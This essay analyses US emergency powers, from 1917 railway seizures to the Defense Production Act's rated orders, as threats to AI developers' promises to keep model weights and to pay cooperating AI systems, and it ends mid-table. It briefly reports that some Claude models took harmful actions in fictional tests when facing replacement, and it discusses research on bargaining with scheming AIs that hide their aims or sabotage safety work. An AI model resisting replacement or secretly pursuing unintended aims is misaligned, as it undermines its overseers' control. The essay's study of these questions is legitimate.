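# Emergency and national-security powers to seize or redirect AI weights and compute

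## What developers promise AI systems and what a government could take

Emergency and national-security powers let a government act on private property and business faster, or further, than ordinary law allows. Governments have used them on ships, factories, steel and bank accounts. The same powers could reach the two things an AI developer cannot do without, its trained models and the computers that run them, as well as its money.

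These powers matter for the fairly new and unusual practice of making promises to AI systems. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has publicly promised to keep its old models in storage, and some researchers want developers to pay AI systems for cooperating, with the payment due years later. To keep such a promise, a developer must still control what it promised when the time comes. A government order can remove that control. An override is a state act that stops a developer from doing what it promised, whether or not the developer wants to comply.

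### Weights and compute

A large AI model is stored as a file containing billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program that uses them gives useful output. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. A government can therefore take a copy for its own use while the developer keeps the model, but to eliminate the model it would have to find every copy.

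The file can't produce an answer until somebody loads it onto suitable chips. These chips are part of compute, which also includes the data centres and power that developers use to train and run models. Most of the chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic that AI models need. An accelerator that is busy with one job is unavailable for any other, so giving it to one user takes it away from others.

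Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a reference page for its customers, shows the difference between keeping a model's weights and keeping the model in service. The company retires old models to free capacity for new ones. Claude Opus 4 left service on 15 June 2026, and requests to it now fail, although Anthropic has promised to keep the weights. Storing a retired model costs little, but serving it to the public is expensive, and the total cost grows roughly in line with the number of models in service.

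### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, commits the company to "preserving the weights of all publicly released models" for at least as long as Anthropic exists. The promise also covers any model that the company puts to major use internally from then on. The statement contains no exceptions. Two of Anthropic's reasons concern the models themselves. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and models might, "most speculatively", have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic also undertook to interview each model when it deprecates it and to record the model's preferences, without committing to act on them.

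Anthropic later restated this promise in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. The company still promises to keep the weights for as long as it exists, but now "except in extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete them. It also says it will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist.

The exception is realistic, since a company can hardly promise to defy a deletion order. But a legal duty to delete is just an example, and the wording leaves open whether a seizure or a freeze would also count. The added sentence about the company's end, which states only an intention to try, partly addresses a complaint about the original text. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz relayed the worry that a promise for the company's lifetime makes the models' fate depend on the company's,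 and he suggested a commitment that others could take over the burden of preserving the weights.

Neither text promises that a retired model will run again. Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company declined to commit to doing the same for every future model. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the possible welfare of digital minds, counts even the promise to store weights as a rare case of an AI company acting out of concern for such minds.

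### Paying an AI system to cooperate

The proposals for payment go much further, but most have not been put into practice. The most detailed is *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A schemer is an AI system that secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. An early schemer is one that is still too weak to have much chance of gaining significant control over the future. The paper puts that chance at no more than about 1 per cent.

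They argue that such a system has poor prospects, because a more capable successor will soon replace it and may well have different aims. So a developer can improve on the system's alternatives without offering very much. In return, the system might reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, or report the security holes it has found. That would help people avoid deploying a later, more dangerous model.

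*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a kind of caution about resources that would lead an AI system to take 40 dollars for certain over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, although the gamble is worth 50 dollars on average. By the same reasoning, the system would prefer a likely, modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion. That preference depends on the payment being likely, and the possibility of a government overriding the developer's promise makes it less likely.

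It is doubtful whether payment influences how present-day models behave. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* recounts an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks, and in some cases also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than three-quarters of the time, and the researchers did pay. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection directly to Fish did. The experiment is better evidence that people can keep a small promise to a model than that the model was motivated by the reward.

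Another obstacle is that AI systems are not legal persons, so they cannot own a fund or sue for one, and somebody else has to hold the assets. Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees represent the AI system's interests. The developer would donate money earmarked for a particular system, and most of it would stay in escrow (held by a third party until someone confirms that the conditions are met). Redwood expects this confirmation to wait until the world has stabilised and better tools can show whether the system kept its side of the deal. Because that judgment depends on old evidence, the foundation may also have to make sure that the weights and the important conversations are preserved.

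Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, relies on named individuals instead. The scheme grew out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil, and it has two layers:

1. The developer signs an ordinary contract with each of several people. Each person publicly recommends that AI systems work for the developer, and the developer owes each of them compensation if the systems comply and would spend the money acceptably.
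2. Each person then promises the AI system to spend the money as it asks. If the developer refuses to pay and the person wins a settlement in court, the promise covers the settlement too.

No court would enforce the second promise, so the system has to trust the person's character. It has to trust the courts only to enforce contracts between people, which they already do routinely. Nardo expects AI systems would want to spread these agreements across people in several countries. A commenter on the post suggested paying the money to an escrow agent at the outset, so that nobody is tempted to keep it.

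Lawyers have outlined other arrangements for holding AI systems' assets. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) compares Weil's scheme with a trust in which the trustee owes enforceable duties even though the beneficiary is not a legal person. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes special corporations through which AI systems would hold assets themselves.

All these arrangements guard mainly against a developer or trustee that breaks its promises. Nardo concedes that contracts would fail if the legal system collapsed in a seizure of power or human extinction. There is less discussion of what happens when the courts are open and everyone is honest, but a valid government order forbids the payment. Stephen Fowler, commenting on Nardo's post, suspected that the whole approach would be "totally unpalatable to any major government", though he admitted that he could not prove it. *How to Count AIs*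 treats exposure to the state as a merit of the corporate form, because it makes an AI system's resources visible to the law and open to confiscation if the system turns out to be misaligned. I doubt that a design could keep this safeguard and also put the assets beyond a government's reach.

Developers could reduce this problem by avoiding long-term promises. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can verifiably complete in the near term. Such deals give a government less time to intervene, but they rule out the long wait that Redwood Research wants for checking whether the AI system really cooperated.

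### The example promise

An invented case makes it possible to compare one legal power with another. A developer makes a deal with a model, M, and promises it:

- a fund of 10 million dollars, which a trustee holds and spends for M's purposes;
- a stored copy of M's weights until 2050;
- the use of 1,000 accelerators for 30 days in 2035, to run M.

This section assumes that M has done everything the deal required, and that the developer and the trustee are both American, solvent and willing to keep the promise. Any failure to keep it would therefore be caused by the government.

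The three parts differ in who controls them and for how long. The trustee holds the money from the start. The developer, or a storage company it pays, must keep a file for more than two decades. The running time is a single month's service, and the developer need not own any of the chips today. It amounts to 720,000 accelerator-hours, or 1.44 million dollars at an assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour. That is much less than the fund, but money is a poor substitute for the chips if the government has priority on every suitable one in 2035.

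### Five things a state can do

A government can take this developer's property, direct how the developer uses it, freeze it, forbid a particular use, or demand information.

The most familiar power is taking, in which the state becomes the owner of property or holds it for as long as it needs it. Requisition, the wartime form, is the compulsory taking of property or its use under a statute, normally for payment. A developer whose data centre is requisitioned loses the use of its machines and has a claim for money instead. Taking is harder to define for weights, because officials can copy them perfectly and leave the developer's own copy untouched.

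When the state directs how a data centre is used, the developer keeps the data centre, runs it with its own staff and usually gets paid, but can't choose whose work comes first. The best-known American law for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President direct private industry for national defence.

Freezing, which lawyers call blocking, leaves title to money or other property with its owner. But nobody, including the owner, may sell, move or spend it without a licence.

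A ban on a use is narrower, since the state might bar a developer only from releasing a model, exporting it or running it for certain customers. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government pulled Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic later listed the model as active again, so the interruption was temporary.

A demand for information seems the mildest measure when it only requires a developer to report on its training runs or hand over safety tests, since the developer can carry on with its business. But because weights are also information, a demand broad enough to cover model files would give the government a working model, which would be hard to distinguish from a taking.

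The effects of these acts overlap. An order that puts a whole data centre on defence work leaves no chips there to run M, which has the same effect as banning M from running there. The legal differences still matter, because each act tends to rest on its own statute, with its own conditions and payment rule. The Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but a developer that only has to stop doing something often gets nothing.

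### What an emergency declaration unlocks

Even after a president declares an emergency, an American official who wants to seize a building, freeze an account or compel a company to accept an order normally needs an act of Congress that grants the power. The Constitution gives the President some authority directly, but the Supreme Court refused in 1952 to let President Truman take over steel mills on that basis.

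Congress has written many laws that give the executive certain powers only during a national emergency. Declaring an emergency makes those powers available but creates no new ones. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the President must also specify which provisions he intends to use before he or his officials can use them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the main statute for blocking foreign-owned property, requires such a declaration.

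Some other powers require a war, but the Defense Production Act's power to prioritise defence orders requires no declared emergency. A developer that watches only for a declaration could therefore miss the order that affects it most. Declaring an emergency over a foreign cyberattack would not by itself let a president requisition a data centre in Texas. A statute would have to grant that power in that situation, and some of the candidate statutes date from the First World War.

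## 1916 to 1948: requisition in the world wars and the statutes that survive

In August 1916, Congress passed an army spending act that gave the President the power to take over any transport system "in time of war". Congress declared war on Germany in April 1917, and by the end of that year Woodrow Wilson had used the power to take over the railways. Requisition has followed much the same course ever since. A statute sets a condition, the President issues an order once the condition is met, the government takes control, and the government and the owner then settle how much the owner is owed.

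### Railways and telephone lines

*A Proclamation* (Wilson, 1917), issued on 26 December, took possession of US railways from noon on 28 December, along with their warehouses, telegraph lines and associated shipping. Possession took effect at that time "without further act or notice", so officials did not have to seize the property physically. The new Director General of Railroads, William McAdoo, could run the railways through their existing boards and staff, who carried on under the old company names until he ordered otherwise. Creditors could no longer seize railway property without his consent. A government that took a data centre in this way could keep the existing engineers in place.

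Federal control changed the railroads' legal position much more than their visible operation. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Northern Pacific Railway Company et al. v. State of North Dakota* (1919) that states could no longer set fares for local journeys, because the United States was running the trains. The railroads' earnings also belonged to the United States.

In return, the owners received an annual payment. Wilson proposed to base it on each railway's average net operating income over the three years to June 1917. The Federal Control Act, passed nearly three months after the seizure, made that average the most he could agree to pay (U.S. Congress, 1918). Such a formula was tolerable for an established railway, but it would underpay a young AI company whose income was growing quickly. A company that earned 100 million, 200 million and 600 million dollars in successive years would get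 300 million for the fourth.

The government next took over the telephone and telegraph systems. On 16 July 1918 Congress allowed the President to take control of them for the rest of the war whenever he thought it necessary for national security or defence. Wilson did so six days later, and his *A Proclamation* (1918) put the Postmaster General in charge from midnight on 31 July. According to a case report on Leagle, a further proclamation on 2 November, nine days before the armistice, took over the marine cables.

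Congress wrote a payment rule for these systems that still appears in American law. The President decides what compensation is just, and an owner who thinks the figure too low receives 75 per cent of it immediately and can sue for more. The government and the telephone companies instead settled the sums by contract in October 1918 and backdated the agreement to the day of the takeover.

South Dakota challenged the telephone seizure, arguing in part that conditions in 1918 had not justified it and that the motives behind it were improper. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider either point. It would decide whether Congress had granted the power, but not whether the President had used it wisely or honestly. This mattered because the government could have mixed motives for a wartime seizure. The railways, for instance, had been in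 economic trouble before the war, and *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* (National Constitution Center, 2021) recounts that Congress and Wilson's administration had spent several years trying to intervene. Under the Court's 1919 reasoning, a developer could argue that a statute does not cover data centres, but a court would not consider an argument that the danger was exaggerated.

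### Omnia: a contract that the government ended

All these payments went to owners. But a requisitioned factory also has customers, some of whom may already have paid for goods they will never receive. The leading case on what the government owes these customers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923).

According to Omnia's lawyers, five business partners sold the makings of a steel plate mill to the Allegheny Steel Company of Pittsburgh in May 1917 for $3,705,000. Allegheny agreed to pay $500,000 in cash and the rest as a discount, which let the partners buy 58,000 tons of steel plate during 1918 for $3,205,000 less than the minimum market value. They transferred the right to 18,000 of those tons to Omnia, a company they owned. Omnia put up letters of credit worth $2,370,000, which helped Allegheny buy its raw materials, and resold all the steel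 in advance.

In October 1917, before Allegheny had delivered anything, the government requisitioned all the steel plate the company would make in 1918. Officials also told Allegheny not to honour Omnia's contract, and threatened to take over the whole plant if it tried. Omnia's lawyers put its loss at $990,000. They argued that the government had taken Omnia's place in the queue, then used materials bought with the help of Omnia's credit to make the same kind of plate.

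Omnia got no compensation. Justice Sutherland, writing for the Court, accepted that its contract was property and that the government would have had to pay for taking it. But he held that the government had taken the steel, not the contract to deliver it. He reasoned that if Allegheny had refused to hand over the steel, the government would have enforced the requisition statute, and Omnia's contract would have been irrelevant. If the government had refused to pay, Allegheny would have claimed just compensation under the Constitution, whatever price it had agreed with Omnia. So the government had acquired no rights under the contract. The contract was "not appropriated but ended", because the requisition had made it impossible to perform.

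Lawyers call this frustration, which ends the duty to perform when an event outside the parties' control makes performance impossible or unlawful. Frustration also protects the supplier. The U.S. Supreme Court relied partly on a 1915 English case in which the Crown requisitioned a parcel of wheat after its owners had sold it but before they delivered it. The sellers owed the buyer no damages because they could not deliver and were not at fault. A customer in Omnia's position therefore probably has no claim against anybody.

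Sutherland also had a practical reason. The government had taken over railways, shipyards, telephone lines and the entire output of factories, and under Omnia's theory it would have owed money on "an appalling number of existing contracts". This explains why a government at war would want the rule, but not why Omnia should bear a cost of the war that taxpayers would have borne if the government had seized steel of the same value already in Omnia's yard.

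Even a contract with the government gives little protection. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man had bought silk from the government and planned to resell it at a profit. The government's Railroad Administration then stopped freight shipments of silk, and he lost the sale. The U.S. Supreme Court awarded him nothing because the embargo was a public and general act, not aimed at his contract.

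### International Paper: a right that the government took

Eight years after Omnia lost, the International Paper Company won with a complaint that sounds much the same. The Niagara Falls Power Company owned a canal above the falls, through which it could draw 10,000 cubic feet of water a second to generate electricity. International Paper had the right to 730 cubic feet a second of that water for its own mill. On 28 December 1917 the Secretary of War requisitioned all the electricity the canal could produce. The next day his representative explained in a letter that the order was meant to cut off International Paper's water and so increase the power company's output. The mill had no water from 7 February until 30 November 1918, which cost International Paper $304,685 in overheads alone.

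In the U.S. Supreme Court's *International Paper Company v. United States* (1931), Justice Holmes held that the government had taken the company's property and had to pay for it. He distinguished *Omnia*, in which the company had only a steelmaker's promise to deliver part of its output, because the paper company already owned part of what the government took. Its right to the water was real estate under New York law, and it owned that right as fully as the power company owned the rest. Holmes thought it made no difference that the government had never used the electricity itself and had directed the power company to supply other firms.

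Both businesses lost a supply they depended on because of a government order addressed to somebody else. The outcomes differed because the two businesses held different kinds of rights. Oddly, this means a customer with a small property right in a canal can recover, while a customer with a very valuable contract cannot. Three of the justices thought the paper company should have lost as well.

A customer who has only a contract can still recover compensation if the government takes over that contract. In *Brooks-Scanlon Corporation v. United States* (1924), officials had requisitioned a half-built ship from a shipyard. They kept the benefit of the buyer's earlier payments, plans and inspections, and got the ship for much less than the market price at the time. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the buyer's place under the contract and so had taken the buyer's rights.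 Omnia's lawyers had argued, without success, that the government had in effect substituted itself for Omnia. Compensation can therefore depend on how officials draft an order. If they requisition future output and ignore existing contracts, the government is less likely to owe the customers anything.

The same distinction would matter for computing. A customer that leases specific machines has a better argument than one that was only promised capacity, although no American court has decided whether such a lease is like a share of a canal.

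### The Second World War

On 16 October 1941, while the country was still at peace, Congress passed a general requisition act for movable property. It covered military equipment and supplies, and the machinery, tools and materials needed to make or operate them. The President first had to find that the need was immediate, that no other source of supply would do, and that he had exhausted every other means of getting the property on fair terms. This act would have fitted accelerators better than any other wartime statute, since a chip that runs military software is plausibly machinery needed to operate military equipment. But the act was temporary and has lapsed, as has the similar title that Congress included in the Defense Production Act in 1950.

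Section 9 of the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, the law that introduced the peacetime draft, let the President place compulsory orders with manufacturers and take over the plant of any that refused. Many of the wartime seizures, however, arose from labour disputes. In June 1941 President Roosevelt sent troops to take over a strike-bound North American Aviation aircraft factory in California, although the company had not refused any order. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 expressly allowed the government to seize plants where a labour dispute was holding up war production.

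The government tested the limits of that act on Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department-store company that had defied the National War Labor Board over a union contract. In April 1944 officials seized its Chicago premises, and soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office. The government soon returned the premises, but in December it seized the company's property in several cities. The act covered facilities equipped for the "manufacture, production, or mining" of articles useful to the war, but Montgomery Ward mainly sold goods. In January 1945 a federal judge in Chicago ruled that selling goods did not count as production. An appeals court reversed him two to one that June, reasoning that production in a war economy included distribution. The government returned the property before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

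The dispute is a useful precedent for AI because Congress wrote these statutes for factories, and a data centre is not obviously a factory. The government took the company's property before the courts had settled what the statute covered, and had held it for months by the time the appeals court ruled.

### The powers still in force

Much wartime law outlasted the wars. In 1973, U.S. *Senate Report 93-549* counted 470 provisions of federal law activated by proclaimed emergencies, including powers to seize property and commodities and to control production. At least three wartime statutes that allow seizure are still in the United States Code.

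Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 is the closest successor to the compulsory orders of 1940. It is codified at 50 U.S.C. 3816, *Utilization of industry*, in an official printing of April 2026. The wartime plant-seizure power, formerly 10 U.S.C. 2538, has been 10 U.S.C. 4882 since January 2022, under the title *Industrial mobilization*. A copy of the U.S. Code checked for updates in July 2026 has the same wording. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which covers radio and wire communications, remains at 47 U.S.C. 606. The U.S. Code as printed in March 2026 lists no substantive change to it since 1951.

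| Power | When the President can use it | What he can do | What the government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 18 of the Selective Service Act (50 U.S.C. 3816) | In peace or war, if national security calls for prompt delivery of goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, or for atomic energy | Order the goods from anyone whose plant, mine or other facility can produce them; if the supplier refuses or fails, take and run any of its facilities | Fair and just compensation for goods, or rent for a facility |
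| Wartime plant seizure (10 U.S.C. 4882) | During war, or when war is imminent | Order products or materials that the supplier makes or could make; after a refusal, take a plant that can make arms or necessary military supplies, or that the supplier could readily convert | Fair and just compensation for goods, or rent for a plant |
| Section 706, radio (47 U.S.C. 606(c)) | After proclaiming war, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency, or to preserve neutrality | Close radio stations, remove their equipment, or put them under a government department | Just compensation for use or control, under the 75 per cent rule |
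| Section 706, wire (47 U.S.C. 606(d)) | After proclaiming war or a threat of war | Do the same to facilities for wire communication | Just compensation for use or control, under the 75 per cent rule |

### Would a data centre count as a plant?

Section 18 is the easiest of these powers to overlook because it requires no war or declared emergency. Before placing an order that will cost more than 25 million dollars, the President must notify the armed services committees of both chambers and wait for 60 days of continuous session. Smaller orders can be placed immediately. The statute lets either chamber block a large order by resolution during the waiting period. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber of Congress cannot veto executive action alone, so this veto is probably unenforceable, though the duty to notify and wait may well survive. At the rent assumed for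 the example promise, 25 million dollars would pay for about 17,000 accelerators for a month.

A supplier that receives an order must give it whatever precedence the President sets, even over orders it accepted earlier. An executive who deliberately refuses can go to prison for up to three years. The President can take possession only if the supplier refuses or fails to perform, but he may then take any of its facilities, including those unrelated to the order.

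A data centre is clearly a facility, but these two statutes may not cover what it produces. Section 18 applies to facilities that can produce "articles or materials", and 10 U.S.C. 4882 applies to plants that can manufacture arms or necessary supplies. Training a model or answering users' requests looks more like a service, and neither statute mentions services, although the Defense Production Act does. A developer could therefore argue, roughly as Montgomery Ward did, that its business falls outside the statutes. Montgomery Ward won before one judge but lost on appeal.

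The government has a better precedent in *International Paper*. Holmes found authority for the Niagara requisition in section 120 of the National Defense Act of 1916, the forerunner of today's 10 U.S.C. 4882, which let the President order a company's usual products in wartime. He accepted that this covered electricity, and even the water that generated it. If electricity is a product, computing time might be one too. But the government in that case had already got what it wanted and was denying its own authority to avoid paying, a defence Holmes gave "scant consideration". A court could easily read the same words more strictly if the government used them to seize a data centre whose owner objected immediately.

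In cloud computing, the company that owns the data centre rents out its machines to others. The President could order computing time from this provider and take its buildings if it refused, although neither statute lets him seize a service as such. An AI developer that rents all its machines would have no say in whether the provider complied. If the developer had only a contract for capacity, it would be in much the same position as Omnia.

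A weights file is not a plant, a mine or a facility, so the government could not use either statute to seize it directly. It could try to order a copy, on the theory that a file is an article or a product. Under section 18 it would also need to show that Congress had authorised the file's purchase exclusively for military use. If the developer refused and the government took the data centre, it would also have the disks that store the weights. The statutes allow the government to run a seized plant and require it to pay rent. Neither statute settles whether it could copy the weights and keep them after returning the building. If it did, rent for the building would poorly compensate the developer for the loss of a trade secret.

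### Would it count as a communications facility?

Modern descriptions of section 706 tend to make it sound broader than it is. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes a power to take control of "wire or radio communication facilities" in wartime or a national emergency. FEMA's summary, *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications*, refers to access to commercial communications during disasters and other emergencies. Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies* reports that some people read the section as an internet "kill switch" and that a bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to amend it.

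In the text of the U.S. Code, however, only the radio power is available in any national emergency. Congress added the wire power in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the President can use it only after he proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States. The wire power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does, and Congress can set an earlier date. Neither a hurricane nor a cyberattack that carried no threat of war would be enough. But the statute doesn't define a threat of war, and after the telephone case of 1919 a president could expect the courts to be reluctant to question his judgment.

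Whether a data centre is a facility for wire communication depends on the definition elsewhere in the Communications Act, which covers the transmission of writing, signs, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable, along with the facilities and services incidental to that transmission. The cables and switches that connect a data centre to the internet fit this definition well, but the accelerators fit it badly because they calculate, and the transmission is arguably incidental to the calculation. A government lawyer would reply that users reach a cloud service only over the network, so the whole building exists to receive and answer their messages. That reading would bring nearly every large computer in the country under a telephone statute, and a court might want clearer words from Congress before accepting it.

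Even under the narrow reading, officials could cause serious disruption by closing only the network connections. The machines inside could keep running, but no outside customer could reach them. The owner might also have no claim under the section, because its payment rule covers the government's use or control of a facility but not its closure alone.

No part of Section 706 describes a weights file. The closest provision is the power to remove a closed facility's "apparatus and equipment", which could include the disks that store a file, but not a copy kept elsewhere.

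## 1950 to 1953: the Defense Production Act and how its orders work

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and the United States had to rearm while its factories were busy making cars, refrigerators and building materials. Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) that September. Its best-known power lets the President put government work at the front of a company's queue, much like the compulsory order in section 18 of the Selective Service Act. But the DPA covers services as well as goods and reaches well beyond military supplies, so it suits computing much better than the surviving plant-seizure statutes do.

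### Seven titles, of which three remain

The original act had seven parts, called titles. Congress let four of them lapse by 1953, as the Korean War ended.

| Title | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priorities and allocations | In force, with an expiry date |
| II | Requisition of property | Lapsed |
| III | Expansion of productive capacity and supply | In force, with an expiry date |
| IV | Price and wage controls | Lapsed |
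| V | Settlement of labour disputes | Lapsed |
| VI | Controls on consumer and property credit | Lapsed |
| VII | General provisions | In force, mostly with an expiry date |

Title II would have worried an AI developer most, because it let the President requisition equipment and supplies, and the materials and facilities needed to make or operate them. He first had to make the same three findings as under the 1941 requisition act. In 1951 Congress narrowed the title by requiring officials to bring condemnation proceedings in court to take land or buildings. Accelerators are plainly equipment, so a president could have taken them under this title. Since Title II lapsed, the DPA has contained no general power to take property from an unwilling owner.

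Title III lets the government give companies financial support through loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and grants, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). President Trump invoked part of the act on 22 October 2026 to offer financial incentives for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Title VII contains the definitions and several separate powers, including one to demand information from businesses.

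Title VII defines "national defense" very broadly, to include military and energy production, space, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Governments have used the act for missiles and to speed up deliveries of baby formula. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that the act has become a general-purpose tool for presidents of both parties to intervene in the economy. The definition is now broad enough to make that a fair description. A government that wanted computing time for cyber defence, or to model an epidemic, would have little trouble fitting its purpose into the act.

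### Priority, compelled acceptance and allocation

The act's main powers are in section 101, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4511 (*Priority in contracts and orders*). The first, priority, lets the President require a company to perform a contract ahead of its other work if he "deems [it] necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

Because priority alone would achieve little against a company that refused to sell to the government, the President can also require any person he finds capable of performing the order to accept it. The section excludes contracts of employment, so an order that obliges a cloud company to supply computing time can't oblige a particular engineer to stay in her job.

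The third power, allocation, is broader than the other two. The President can distribute materials, services and facilities in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence. Congress added services to this list in 1991.

The President delegates these powers to departments, each responsible for certain resources. The Department of Commerce handles most industrial goods and services, including computing, and lets other departments, such as Defense, place orders under its rules. Section 101 requires the departments to write rules for both emergency and non-emergency conditions.

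Commerce's rules describe three types of allocation order, and each has an obvious use in computing:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for defence orders that have not yet arrived. Commerce could tell a cloud provider to keep 20,000 accelerators free.
- A directive makes a company do something or stop doing it. Commerce could tell a provider to switch machines from training commercial models to government work.
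- An allotment sets the most that anyone may use for a stated purpose, such as a ceiling on the accelerators available for training new models.

A company must accept and comply with every allocation order it receives, except as allowed by *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations). Allocation orders are much rarer than priority orders. The government rationed steel, copper and aluminium among manufacturers during the Korean War, and in April 2020 it used allocation to stop companies exporting certain masks and gloves without permission.

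### The extra finding for the civilian market

Congress cut back Title I in 1952 and 1953. Under section 101(b), the President can't control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. He must also find that the government could not otherwise meet its defence needs for the material without disrupting normal distribution badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

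Section 101(b) requires a finding before the government can ration a whole market, so an order to one cloud provider would not normally trigger it. A national scheme for deciding which companies could buy accelerators would, because chips are materials. It is less clear whether the requirement covers computing time, because section 101(a) lists materials, services and facilities separately, while section 101(b) mentions only materials. The government could argue that it therefore needs no finding to ration a service. A developer would reply that the act defines materials to include services ancillary to their use, and that renting out a chip is such a service.

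Even if the finding is necessary, it may not delay a president for long. In March 2020 President Trump made it in a single sentence that covered all the health and medical resources needed to respond to COVID-19, including ventilators and protective equipment. He then allowed the health secretary to identify further resources that met the test.

Section 102 forbids hoarding. Once the President designates a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more of it than their business or household reasonably needs, or stockpile it to resell above the market price. If accelerators were designated, a developer that had bought them now and stored them for use in the 2030s would have to justify the stockpile as a reasonable business need. Buying chips early therefore does not fully remove the risk that the government will have priority later.

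### How the rating system works

Most orders under Title I are routine. Commerce's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (DPAS), let officials put a priority rating on an ordinary purchase, which makes it a rated order. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, counted more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between the 2018 and 2024 fiscal years, or nearly a thousand a day, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse* (Ramish, Prince and Amorosi, 2025), a note by lawyers at Haynes Boone.

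Rated orders are either DO or DX. A DO order takes priority over all unrated work, and a DX order takes priority over both. The Pentagon's leadership reserves the DX rating for programmes of the highest national priority. Orders with the same rating rank equally, so a second DO order can't displace the first.

A rated order must show its rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), and the signature or name of someone authorized to place it. It must also state that the supplier has to follow the DPAS rules, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) sets out. A company that gets an email from an official asking for urgent help can check it against these four requirements to see whether it is a formal order.

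The rating also applies down the supply chain. eCFR's *Extension of priority ratings* requires a company to use rated orders to buy what it needs to fill a rated order. If a cloud provider buys network switches for a defence job, it passes the rating to the switch maker, which may then delay switches for another data centre. The customer waiting on that data centre may never have dealt with the cloud provider or the government.

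### When a company can refuse

Under 15 C.F.R. 700.13, a company must by default accept every rated order, regardless of its existing commitments. The rule, reproduced in FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, also bars the company from charging more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one.

The company must refuse a delivery date that it can't meet, or one that would interfere with an earlier order of equal or higher rating. It must then offer the earliest date it can meet, and it can't refuse because of a conflict with unrated or lower-rated work. FEMA's parallel rule for the resources it controls, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders*, also requires the supplier to offer the earliest possible date.

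In five other cases the company may refuse if it chooses, provided it does not discriminate among customers:

1. The buyer will not or can't meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
2. The company does not supply that item or perform that service.
3. The company produces the item or service only for its own use, and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
4. The buyer is somebody other than the US government, and makes the item or performs the service itself.
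5. Filling the order would break another Commerce rule or order issued under the DPA or related statutes.

The second and third grounds matter most for AI. A developer that sells answers from its model but has never sold a copy of the weights could rely on the second, although lawyers have disputed since 2023 whether the act covers weights and safeguards at all. The third would help a developer that owns a data centre and uses all of it, but selling spare capacity weakens this protection. If the developer rented out 5,000 idle accelerators last year, it has to accept rated orders up to that amount.

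These grounds are not very secure because they are in a regulation, which Commerce can amend and which allows Commerce to direct otherwise in a particular case. Congress did not put them in section 101, which requires only that the President find the company capable of doing the work.

A company may also have little time to consider an order. The deadline for responding to routine orders is measured in working days, but an urgent order for emergency preparedness can specify a different deadline. Under Commerce's 2014 version of the rule, that deadline could be as short as six hours if the disaster had already happened.

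### A cloud provider with 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a cloud provider owns 100,000 accelerators. It has promised 90,000 to customers, none of whom has a rated order, and 10,000 are idle. The government then places a DO order for the use of 40,000 accelerators for 30 days, starting on a fixed date.

The provider must fill the order, but it should disturb other customers only as much as necessary. It therefore uses its 10,000 idle machines first, then takes the other 30,000 from those it has promised to ordinary customers. Those customers are left with 60,000, two-thirds of what they paid for or reserved.

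The DPAS rules rank rated orders above unrated ones, but they do not rank unrated orders against each other. The provider can therefore choose which unrated orders to delay or leave unfilled, within the terms of its contracts. The table compares two choices for a provider with three hypothetical customers.

| Customer | Accelerators promised | Left after equal cuts | Left if the provider protects the AI developer |
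|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 45,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 |
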